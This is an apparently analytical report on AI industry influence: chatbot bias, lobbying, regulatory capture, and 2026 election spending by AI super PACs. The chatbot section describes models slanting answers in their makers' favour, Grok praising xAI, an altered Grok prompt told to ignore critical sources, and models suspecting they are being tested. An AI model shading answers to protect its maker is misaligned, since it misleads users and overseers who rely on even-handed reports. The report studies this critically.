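A social media post's reach depends on how many people share it and how the platform ranks it. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) reports that posts by executives, investors and AI researchers got about three times as many likes and shares as posts by people who emphasise the harm to workers.

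This result is unreliable. Bose picked the 20 accounts by hand, ten for each side, and the first group had about nine times as many followers on average. The "labour" accounts belonged mostly to journalists and technology commentators, not to people who had lost their jobs. Neither an earlier sample, which Bose collected by keyword search, nor a sample from Reddit showed a difference between the sides.

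Bose says the gap remains after correcting for followers, at 2.7 to 1. But the correction divides each score by the *logarithm* of the follower count, which shrinks a ninefold difference in followers to about 17%. Dividing by the follower count itself would reverse the result, giving the labour side roughly three times as much engagement per follower. That would overcorrect if large accounts normally get less engagement per follower, so the data can't settle the question. In a regression that controlled for followers, the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant.

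A large randomised experiment on Twitter (now X), published in 2022, provides better evidence that a platform's ranking can favour one side of a debate. The personalised timeline gave right-leaning political content an advantage in six of the seven countries studied, though the experiment was not about AI. Companies and campaign groups can also pay influencers to reach more people.

### Chatbots on their makers' scandals

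A chatbot can affect what people believe about its maker more directly than a newspaper can, because the maker builds the chatbot itself. OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid them from steering users through "selective emphasis", among other methods. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models follow such rules.

They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. Most came from two years of the *New York Times* and Hacker News, a website where users share and vote on links, and the rest were suggested by experts or added by Finke and Casper. They gave the stories to 21 models, three from each company, using 25 prompts. Some prompts asked whether the article was correct or how it reflected on the company and its chief executive. Other language models graded the answers for favourable wording, content and completeness, without being told which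 model had written them.

A simple average would be misleading, since some models are kinder than others and some scandals are worse than others. Finke and Casper's measure of partiality allows for both. Suppose that 0 is an entirely unfavourable answer and 1 an entirely favourable one, and that xAI's models average 0.60 on stories about xAI and 0.50 on stories about other companies. If the other companies' models average 0.45 and 0.50 on the same two sets of stories, then

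partiality = (0.60 − 0.50) − (0.45 − 0.50) = 0.15

The full calculation also adjusts for differences between prompts and between the models that did the grading. Scores can range from −1 to 1, and 0 means that a company's models treat it the same way they treat other companies.

| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
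| Anthropic | +0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance. When Finke and Casper shuffled the scores a million times, in a test they had preregistered, they almost never got gaps as large. The graders showed no sign of favouring their own makers, and differences in how recent the models' knowledge was did not explain the results. The findings for DeepSeek and Alibaba are less certain to apply to other stories, because there were few suitable stories about either company.

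The effects are small for any single answer. On the graders' five-point scale, xAI's partiality amounts to about 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's to about 0.15. Finke and Casper argue that a score of 0.15 understates the problem, since no usable chatbot could score close to 1. They also point out that users can't detect such a bias in ordinary conversations, and that every copy of a model repeats it.

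Some of the most biased answers are easier to recognise. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had reportedly consulted Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. When asked how a user who had read this should change their behaviour towards xAI, Grok 4.3 replied that no changes were needed and praised xAI's transparency. Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favourable to xAI, so it isn't typical.

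A positive score doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, because some news stories are unfair and a model may be right to defend its maker. But if accuracy were the only reason for the positive scores, other companies' models should have defended the same company just as strongly. A company's models could also score highly by being too harsh on its competitors. The experiment didn't measure whether users believed the answers. In an earlier experiment, one-sided texts about AI and the environment changed people's views considerably, but those texts were much less subtle than the chatbots' answers.

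Finke and Casper consider three possible causes. The company may have trained its model to favor the company on purpose. It may have done so by accident, for instance by training the model on flattering text written by employees. Or the model may have developed its own goal of protecting its maker.

There is some evidence that a chatbot's instructions can affect what it says about its maker. In 2025, an xAI executive acknowledged that an employee had changed Grok's instructions so that it would ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. He said the employee had acted without approval and that xAI had reversed the change. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should be even-handed on political subjects but also "quite cautious" about harming Anthropic's reputation. That instruction concerns harm from Claude's own actions, but it could also lead Claude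 to defend the company.

The third cause fits the results least well. If capable models tended to become loyal to their makers without encouragement, Google's models should show it too, and the newest models should probably show it most. But in all four companies with a significant result, the newest model was the least biased toward its maker. Companies may be fixing the problem, or this may be a coincidence.

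Newer models may also be better at recognising a test. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models suggested that the user might be testing them, usually because the story was too recent to be in their training data. One wrote that the user might be testing whether it would accept fabricated documents that made Anthropic look bad as real. That suspicion could make a model more partial by giving it a reason to dismiss bad news about its maker.

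The bias could also reach people who never use a chatbot, because journalists use these models for research and writing. Finke and Casper recommend that journalists use models from more than one company, or avoid them, when writing about politically sensitive subjects. They also suggest that companies train their models to disclose the conflict of interest, which Claude already did in a small fraction of its answers.

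## What lobbying records and interviews reveal

Companies can also directly lobby the legislators and officials who write laws. If the blocked-demand explanation is right, money spent on lobbying should change laws without changing public opinion. Testing this requires knowing who lobbied, what they asked for, and what officials would have done anyway. Public records mostly show who lobbied.

### What each kind of record leaves out

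Lobbyists in Washington must report every quarter who hired them, roughly how much they were paid and which subjects they raised. They don't have to report which side the client took or how much of the money went on each subject. A company that lobbied on "artificial intelligence" may have wanted a stricter law, a weaker one or a government contract. Keyword searches also miss some activity, since a client who lobbied for data centres may have written only "energy infrastructure", as Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) note in *Generative Influence*, a study for the campaign group Public Citizen. In the European Union (EU), organisations declare their own annual lobbying budgets in a public register, usually for all subjects together.

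Federal agencies publish the comments they receive on proposed rules, so outsiders can read what each company asked for. It is harder to tell whether a comment changed anything. One study of 854 federal rules found that when agencies cited a comment, they had left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

Hearings are also public, but the committee chooses the witnesses. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, and argues that senators took up the industry's ideas. Some of the evidence is good. Sam Altman told the senators that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer, but a senator later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". A weaker example is that an Nvidia executive and a senator both said the AI genie was out of the bottle, because the senator said it two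 hearings before the executive did. Leach also describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but at least eight of the 21 witnesses worked for technology companies, and the share reaches about half only with Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, two academics who favour strict rules and whom Leach classes as partly industry.

Interviews can reveal private dinners and phone calls that no form records, but they depend on people's memories and on who agrees to talk.

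### Lobbyists and money

In 2025, 3,570 people reported lobbying the US government on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles, according to Tanglis and O'Grady. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Many worked for several clients, so there were 6,110 lobbyist-client pairs. The client was a company or trade association in 82% of these pairs, and a union, university or advocacy group in the other 18%. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of all kinds, had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55).

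These figures count anyone who mentioned the subject even once, so they are a poor measure of lobbying effort. They also depend on the search terms. Tanglis and O'Grady found 1,024 organisations lobbying on AI issues in 2025, while the research group OpenSecrets counted 774, as reported in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. Spending estimates are similarly rough. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) estimates that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025.

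Spending has kept rising. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). But Meta also lobbies on children's safety, privacy and many other issues.

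POGO reports that companies' positions vary and that some want more oversight, although a campaigner for stricter rules told it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic, which has supported several AI safety laws, spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Some of Anthropic's spending may have gone to matters other than AI safety rules, since it also sells to the government and had a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

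In Brussels, the digital industry's declared lobbying budgets grew from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025 (Agence Europe, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025)). The industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023 (Digital Watch, *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*). A 2026 count put technology companies' spending lower, at €73 million, but it covered only organisations that spend at least €1 million each (Pisonero Hernández, *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (2026)). Technology was still the biggest-spending sector in that count, ahead of banking.

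American companies also get the most meetings. According to a *Financial Times* analysis reported in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026), Google has had 302 meetings with EU policymakers since the 2024 European election, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, more than any single European company. The EU totals come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, but they are based on figures the companies declared themselves.

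Tanglis and O'Grady claim more than their data support when they write that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. Congress also passed no significant AI rules between 2020 and 2022, when the number of AI lobbyists was flat. The prospect of new laws may also have caused some of the lobbying.

### What policy experts say happens in private

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think tank researchers and grantmakers. None of the interviewees worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

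| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research and supporting academics who already agree | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts and promoting favourable examples | 9 |
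| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and admired executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying official processes | 1 |
| Information overload | Burying officials in material | 1 |

Five other channels, including personal networks and the "revolving door" between government and industry jobs, came up in three to six interviews each. Interviewees gave several examples of the revolving door. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. A top aide to the US Senate's majority leader took a policy job at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the leader's first private forum on AI.

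According to the interviewees, companies set the agenda partly by presenting safety and innovation as a choice, or by telling officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China. They also promote their own voluntary policies as the starting point for a law. One former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details because they have most of the data, so critics who debate them on those details usually lose. This resembles manufactured confusion, but it is aimed at a few dozen officials rather than the public.

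The numbers are counts of interviews in which an expert named a channel, not of instances of influence. Experts may also have named a channel because it was in the table in front of them, and agenda-setting is broad enough that almost any conversation with a policymaker could count. But the experts were well placed to know, and they did not simply repeat the worst accusations, since most did not think the industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

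Wei and colleagues count a policy as regulatory capture only if industry influenced it and the result is against the public interest. This definition is sensible but hard to apply, because the experts they interviewed named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve. Most of the experts feared capture that led to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to keep out competitors, and two of those doubted that this was happening.

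### Mechanisms of capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues define capture much more broadly. They list 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence on knowledge and public debate. Pairs of researchers looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Nearly half of the articles also contained an argument that served to justify capture. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%.

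The list is so broad that the total is hard to interpret. It counts both an allegation that a company broke copyright law and exaggerated claims about what a product can do as mechanisms of capture. Wei and colleagues would want to know whether either one changed a policy. Some people who argue that a rule would stifle innovation also believe it, and for some rules they may be right.

The results also depended heavily on how the articles were chosen. Researchers had collected 25 of them because they were about regulation and capture, while the other 75 were a sample of Reuters reports published around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Neither figure measures how common lobbying is, and the low one doesn't show that it is rare, because routine lobbying seldom makes the news.

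The two readers of each article often disagreed at first. They recorded exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion. This can correct oversights, but it doesn't show that other readers would reach the same answers.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge their study's main limitation, which is that it "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs" or to identify what causes it. Yet they conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which is a judgement about its extent. The study is more useful as a checklist for investigators than as a measurement of capture.

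### Who brings evidence to regulators

Regulators depend on companies for technical knowledge, so one theory of capture is that companies win by supplying so much of it that nobody else can compete. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract every source cited in the comments, after checking the model's accuracy on a sample they had labeled by hand.

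Businesses sent the most comments, but in comments of the same length they cited fewer sources than universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies. Only individuals cited fewer. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources, while a university or civil society group cited more than nine. Universities also cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did in comments of the same length.

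This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, at least in public comments. It also fits Wei and colleagues' interviews, in which only one of 17 interviewees mentioned information overload. Tran and colleagues add that one might expect companies that call for "evidence-based" policy to provide more evidence.

But comments can be informative without citations. A company that describes how its own model behaves may have nothing to cite, because the facts are in its private files. Businesses may also leave formal arguments to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual firms did. Tran and colleagues note that the industry has a large advantage in lobbying, testimony and the media, so its weak showing in comments may mean that it has better ways to make its case.

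A commenter who cites many sources isn't necessarily impartial. Just 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all citations to an organisation's own work, and of these, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that the risk of selective evidence comes more from particular organisations than from industry as a whole.

None of these studies follows a proposal through to a decision. Three recent decisions give a better idea of what lobbying can and can't achieve.

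### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have applied to developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic dangers, be able to shut them down, and accept liability if they failed to take reasonable care. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024 by about three to one in each chamber, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

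The public seems to have favoured the bill, although support ranged from 70% in a poll by one of its supporters to 28% in a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce that described the bill in hostile terms. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. Elon Musk, the actors' union and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, including an end to the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of these changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

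Blocked demand could explain this outcome, because the legislature passed a popular bill and Newsom vetoed it. The industry had much more to gain from persuading him than from persuading voters. Other explanations also fit. Well-known AI researchers disagreed about the bill, and some of its critics had no obvious financial interest. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones used in sensitive settings might be more dangerous. His state's budget also relies on taxes from technology companies and their employees, so he had reason to worry about the industry even without being lobbied.

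A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents but drops most of SB 1047's other demands. The industry opposed it less strongly, and Anthropic endorsed it. Opposition therefore seems to have influenced how strict the law was more than whether California had one.

### Pre-emption

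The industry did much worse when it asked Congress to override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz then rewrote the clause to pressure states through federal broadband money. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly supported the ban, and Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) calls such pre-emption a dominant subject of AI lobbying that year. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

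The senators were less united than the vote suggests. A compromise had just collapsed, and even Cruz voted against the clause once it was certain to fail. Still, companies had lobbied hard for something that most voters opposed, and they lost. Voters had powerful allies, including 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, who objected partly to protect their own powers. Child safety groups also objected, as did musicians who wanted to keep a Tennessee law against AI imitations of their voices. Dario Amodei argued against the ban in the *New York Times*. Culpepper's theory predicts that business loses influence when an issue draws public attention, as this one did.

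Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn, through a defence bill, and failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and allowing agencies to withhold some federal funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. He did not need the Senate's agreement, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. The threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may still discourage states from passing new ones.

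Trump's advisers included technology investors who already opposed state rules, so the order doesn't prove that lobbying worked. The dispute was still unsettled by autumn 2026. The American Action Forum, a non-profit group that POGO cites, counted at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that blocking state rules is also a main aim of the industry's super PACs.

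### The delay of the EU's AI Act

The EU passed the AI Act in 2024, and most of its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that would postpone these duties until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The EU has since adopted a delay.

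Nobody seems to have run a good poll of Europeans about this delay. But in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Germans had one of the strongest preferences for safety over innovation, which suggests that the delay was not a response to public demand.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the package, article by article, with technology companies' lobbying papers and found many of the companies' requests in it. Business and Human Rights Centre's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026) summarises their case. The overlap is good evidence that companies got much of what they wanted, but the Commission may have wanted some of it anyway. It had spent a year promising to simplify rules, after Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, wrote a report blaming regulation for part of Europe's economic weakness. The US government was also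 pressing the EU to relax its digital laws.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, also called for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's biggest tech CEOs form lobby group to von der Leyen* that seven large European firms have since set up a permanent group to press the Commission's president for faster deregulation.

The official reason for the delay was that companies need detailed technical standards to know how to comply, and the bodies that write them were far behind schedule. This was true, and enforcing duties that nobody knew how to meet would have been unfair. But companies help write the standards, so the industry may be partly responsible for the delay. One of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 suspected some companies of deliberately slowing that work, though no other interviewee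 mentioned it. Unless that expert was right, the EU set a deadline it could not meet.

The blocked-demand explanation fits the EU case better than it fits the American fight over pre-emption. Few voters follow the timetable for technical standards, so companies and officials could settle the matter with little public attention.

### Who pays for the other side

Groups that want stricter rules also lobby, and they depend on wealthy donors. The largest funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has given hundreds of millions of dollars for AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million.

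Paid fellowships have attracted the most criticism. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz, was financing the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI specialists working in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said the fellows drew policymakers' attention to one billionaire's worries about distant catastrophes and away from bias and other present harms. They also pointed to a possible conflict of interest, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and strict licensing might protect established companies from new competitors.

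Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and that its funders did not choose where fellows worked or what they did. The offices chose the fellows and could ignore their advice. This reasonably answers the claim that donors give orders, but donors can also gain influence by funding people who already share their concerns, as funders of journalism can.

Technology companies fund government staff in the same way. *Politico* also reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supported a programme that placed AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that some government jobs exist only because outsiders pay for them. The lobbying records don't include either kind of fellow, so the 18% share for non-corporate lobbying leaves out some influence on both sides.

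Researchers who study corporate influence have funders too. Wei was a fellow at RAND, a research organisation that has received large grants from Open Philanthropy. Birhane's laboratory receives money from foundations including MacArthur and Luminate, which support work on the social harms of technology. This funding is a reason to check the researchers' methods, as readers would with a company's research.

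A company can profit directly from weakening a rule, while most donors to AI safety work lose money by funding it. But sincere donors can be wrong, and voters can't remove them. Nobody has measured whether fellows funded by either side change the bills their offices write. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that technical experts sometimes make an office less likely to propose the most extreme regulation, so fellows funded by safety donors might even moderate a bill. Congress could depend less on both groups of fellows by paying for its own experts, as it did until it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

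## Political advertising and election money in 2025 and 2026

Donors can try to influence elections, whereas lobbyists have to work with whichever legislators the voters elect. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, people with a stake in AI did this mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. If the blocked-demand explanation is right, their money should affect who makes the laws without changing what voters think of AI. It should pay for messages that cast doubt on AI's dangers if the manufactured-confusion explanation is right.

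### The two networks

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state AI laws. Koltai's (2026) Bellingcat investigation, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traces $125 million of its funding to OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders.

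Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it. Its central non-profit, Public First Action, says it has raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, June 2026). Anthropic has given the non-profit $40 million. Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. That condition may make little difference, because Anthropic's money can pay for staff and policy work, which leaves more of other donors' money for campaigning. Anthropic's employees have also given directly to the Public First super PAC, supplying about $3.2 million of the $4.9 million it had raised by September, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

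The two central organisations buy few advertisements themselves and pass money to committees that each work within one party and have names that don't mention AI. The table combines the totals in PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026), which cover filings up to 11 November, with Transformer's figure for Building the Future, a committee that spent on only one candidate.

| Network | Committee | Works within | Spent on federal races |
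|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Think Big | Democratic Party | $19.7 million |
| Leading the Future | American Mission | Republican Party | $16.3 million |
| Leading the Future | Building the Future | Republican Party | $2.5 million |
| Public First | Jobs and Democracy | Democratic Party | $18.9 million |
| Public First | Defending Our Values | Republican Party | $7.9 million |

The totals are $38.5 million for Leading the Future and $26.8 million for Public First. Trackers' figures differ slightly. In early December, Transformer put Think Big at $18.8 million and Jobs and Democracy at $18.5 million.

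Public First also had allies. *The AI Factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute (Gage, 2026), reports that all the super PACs favouring stricter rules spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million for the industry side. The industry figure may leave out $8.2 million that Think Big spent against one candidate, because it matches PaidForPolitics' count of spending in favour of candidates. Even so, the side favouring stricter rules probably spent at least as much on federal races as the industry's opponents of regulation. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a total of $79 million for both sides, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

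Both networks have made their money harder to trace. Leading the Future names its donors, but a complaint that the Campaign Legal Center filed with the Federal Election Commission in May accuses Think Big and American Mission of hiding what they bought. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that each allegedly sent over 90% of its spending to two Delaware companies, which were registered on the same day and listed mail centres as their addresses. The Campaign Legal Center calls them shell companies.

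Public First's committees get most of their money from the non-profit Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* reports that Public First Action also gave money to the Latino Victory Fund, which spent $2 million to help Manny Rutinel win a Democratic primary in Colorado. This was legal, and the fund didn't have to disclose the payment until after the vote. Voters who saw the advertisements from a group for Latino representation could not know that a group concerned with AI was helping to pay for them.

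### Advertisements that leave out AI

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates and found that the two networks' advertisements often did not mention AI. In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both groups. Public First's committees also took opposite attitudes to Trump in advertisements praising a Republican and a Democrat in Texas.

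These messages can reach voters who hear little else about a candidate. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting Gober in his primary.

The advertisements conceal why their sponsor cares who wins, so a voter who wants strict AI rules could help elect someone who opposes them. This is closer to the blocked-demand explanation than to manufactured confusion about AI. Someone who watches the advertisement for Gober learns nothing about AI, true or false, and should be as worried about it as before. Leaving AI out of the advertisements also keeps its salience low, which helps business by Culpepper's account.

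Most voters disagree with Leading the Future about AI, so it had an obvious reason to avoid the subject. Public First's position is popular, yet its committees often avoided AI too, presumably because they expected other subjects to win more votes. This is some evidence that voters in those districts cared less about AI than polls about regulation might suggest.

### The Alex Bores primary

The most expensive contest between the networks was a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator and former engineer at the data company Palantir who had co-written the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety. He also wanted national rules on AI development, chatbots and data centres. According to NOTUS, Leading the Future made him its first target.

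One of the network's advertisements attacked Bores for wanting to regulate AI. Others accused him of "enabling ICE and powering their deportations", because Palantir had worked with ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. The blog post *The Influence Machine* notes that Joe Lonsdale, a founder of Palantir, was among the network's backers. Donors who objected to Palantir's work for ICE were unlikely to fund the same network as Lonsdale, so the network seems to have chosen this attack because it would hurt Bores most among Democrats.

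On 4 June, Transformer's tracker showed that three groups had spent $5.5 million supporting Bores and Think Big had spent $4.2 million opposing him. Spending then rose sharply. Sledge puts the two networks' combined total at $21.3 million, and a later count by PaidForPolitics puts it at $23.2 million, with $15.0 million from Public First's side and $8.2 million from Leading the Future's. Bores also had at least $2.5 million from two other groups: You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, and Dream NYC, whose donors included staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. AI money supporting him was therefore more than twice the AI money opposing him.

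Bores lost. He came second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future could reasonably count this as a success, because it set out to keep Bores, the author of an AI law, out of Congress. But his supporters bought much more advertising, so he should have won if advertising had decided the race. His defeat also did little to weaken support for AI rules in Congress, given Lasher's position. Bores argued afterwards that the money had at least drawn attention to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article. He had an interest in saying so, but an $8 million attack on a state legislator does attract reporters.

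The election result can't show how well the advertisements worked. The attacks might have lost Bores five points and his supporters' advertisements might have won back four, or neither might have changed any votes. The result would look much the same either way. Voters also had reasons unrelated to AI for choosing between the candidates.

The race used up much of both networks' money. Public First's side spent more than half of its total for the election cycle on Bores, which left much less for candidates elsewhere. The attack therefore succeeded if it was partly meant to draw its opponents into an expensive fight.

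### A turn to safe seats

The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but much less afterwards. Five days before the election, Sledge used filings and independent ratings of how close each race was to calculate that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in the bank.

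Sledge suggests that the super PACs held back because they had realised how much the public disliked data centres and feared losing jobs. The timing fits, and a candidate in a close race might well have found the industry's support embarrassing. But there are other reasons to spend this way. In a district that always elects the same party, the primary effectively chooses the member of Congress, and few people vote in it. Donating to a certain winner may also earn that person's gratitude.

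Backing favourites also produces impressive statistics. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes this strategy at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. It could still advertise a success rate of about 92%. Similarly, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, and only one had lost.

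The 5% figure probably rose in the last week of the campaign. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent a total of about $10 million on the general election, $2.6 million more than it had by 26 October, and that it spent the most on a competitive Senate race in South Carolina.

### The November results

Two committees in the network spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future also lost the other two competitive general-election races that Gage lists, in Montana and North Carolina. However, White (2026) shows in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that its North Carolina money went into the primary.

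Measured by dollars spent, its record looks better. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) found that 69% of the $6.8 million that Think Big and American Mission spent in called general-election races backed the winner, compared with 44% for all outside groups. But those two committees mostly chose safe seats, and including the $2.5 million that Building the Future spent on Graham lowers the share to about 50%.

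Public First's results are more informative, because it backed candidates from both parties for the same reason. The four Democrats Gage lists all won, including Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047. Four of the five Republicans she lists lost. The candidates' party mattered far more than their support for AI safety, in a year when Democrats took control of Congress and gained more than 40 House seats. If support for AI safety had decided these races, the Republicans should have done about as well as the Democrats.

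Guardrails Alliance, funded by technology workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, led by former Democratic campaign staff, attacked candidates they associated with the AI industry. Gage reports that they were "11 for 11", but Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, appears on both groups' lists, so they defeated ten people, nine of them Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the national swing.

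Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats in important races. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is much stronger evidence than the polls from earlier in the year that voters cared about these issues, but people readily agree that a subject mattered when a pollster names it. The question also combined AI with data centres, and a voter worried about electricity bills may not care whether companies test their models for dangerous abilities.

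Local ballots avoid some of these problems because people voted on data centres directly. The industry lost 40 of 41 measures in ten states, so any promises of jobs and tax revenue mostly failed to win these places over. The votes probably took place where opponents were already organised, so they don't represent the whole country. But a Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area.

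### Selling AI to the public

Some of the industry's money went toward changing people's minds about AI. Build American AI, a non-profit tied to Leading the Future, paid social media influencers to promote American AI and present Chinese AI as a threat. WIRED's investigation, *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*, describes an Instagram video by Melissa Strahle, a lifestyle influencer with 1.4 million followers. Standing in front of an American flag, she said that AI let her focus on what mattered most and that the country needed to invest in it. She labelled the video an advertisement but did not disclose who had paid for it.

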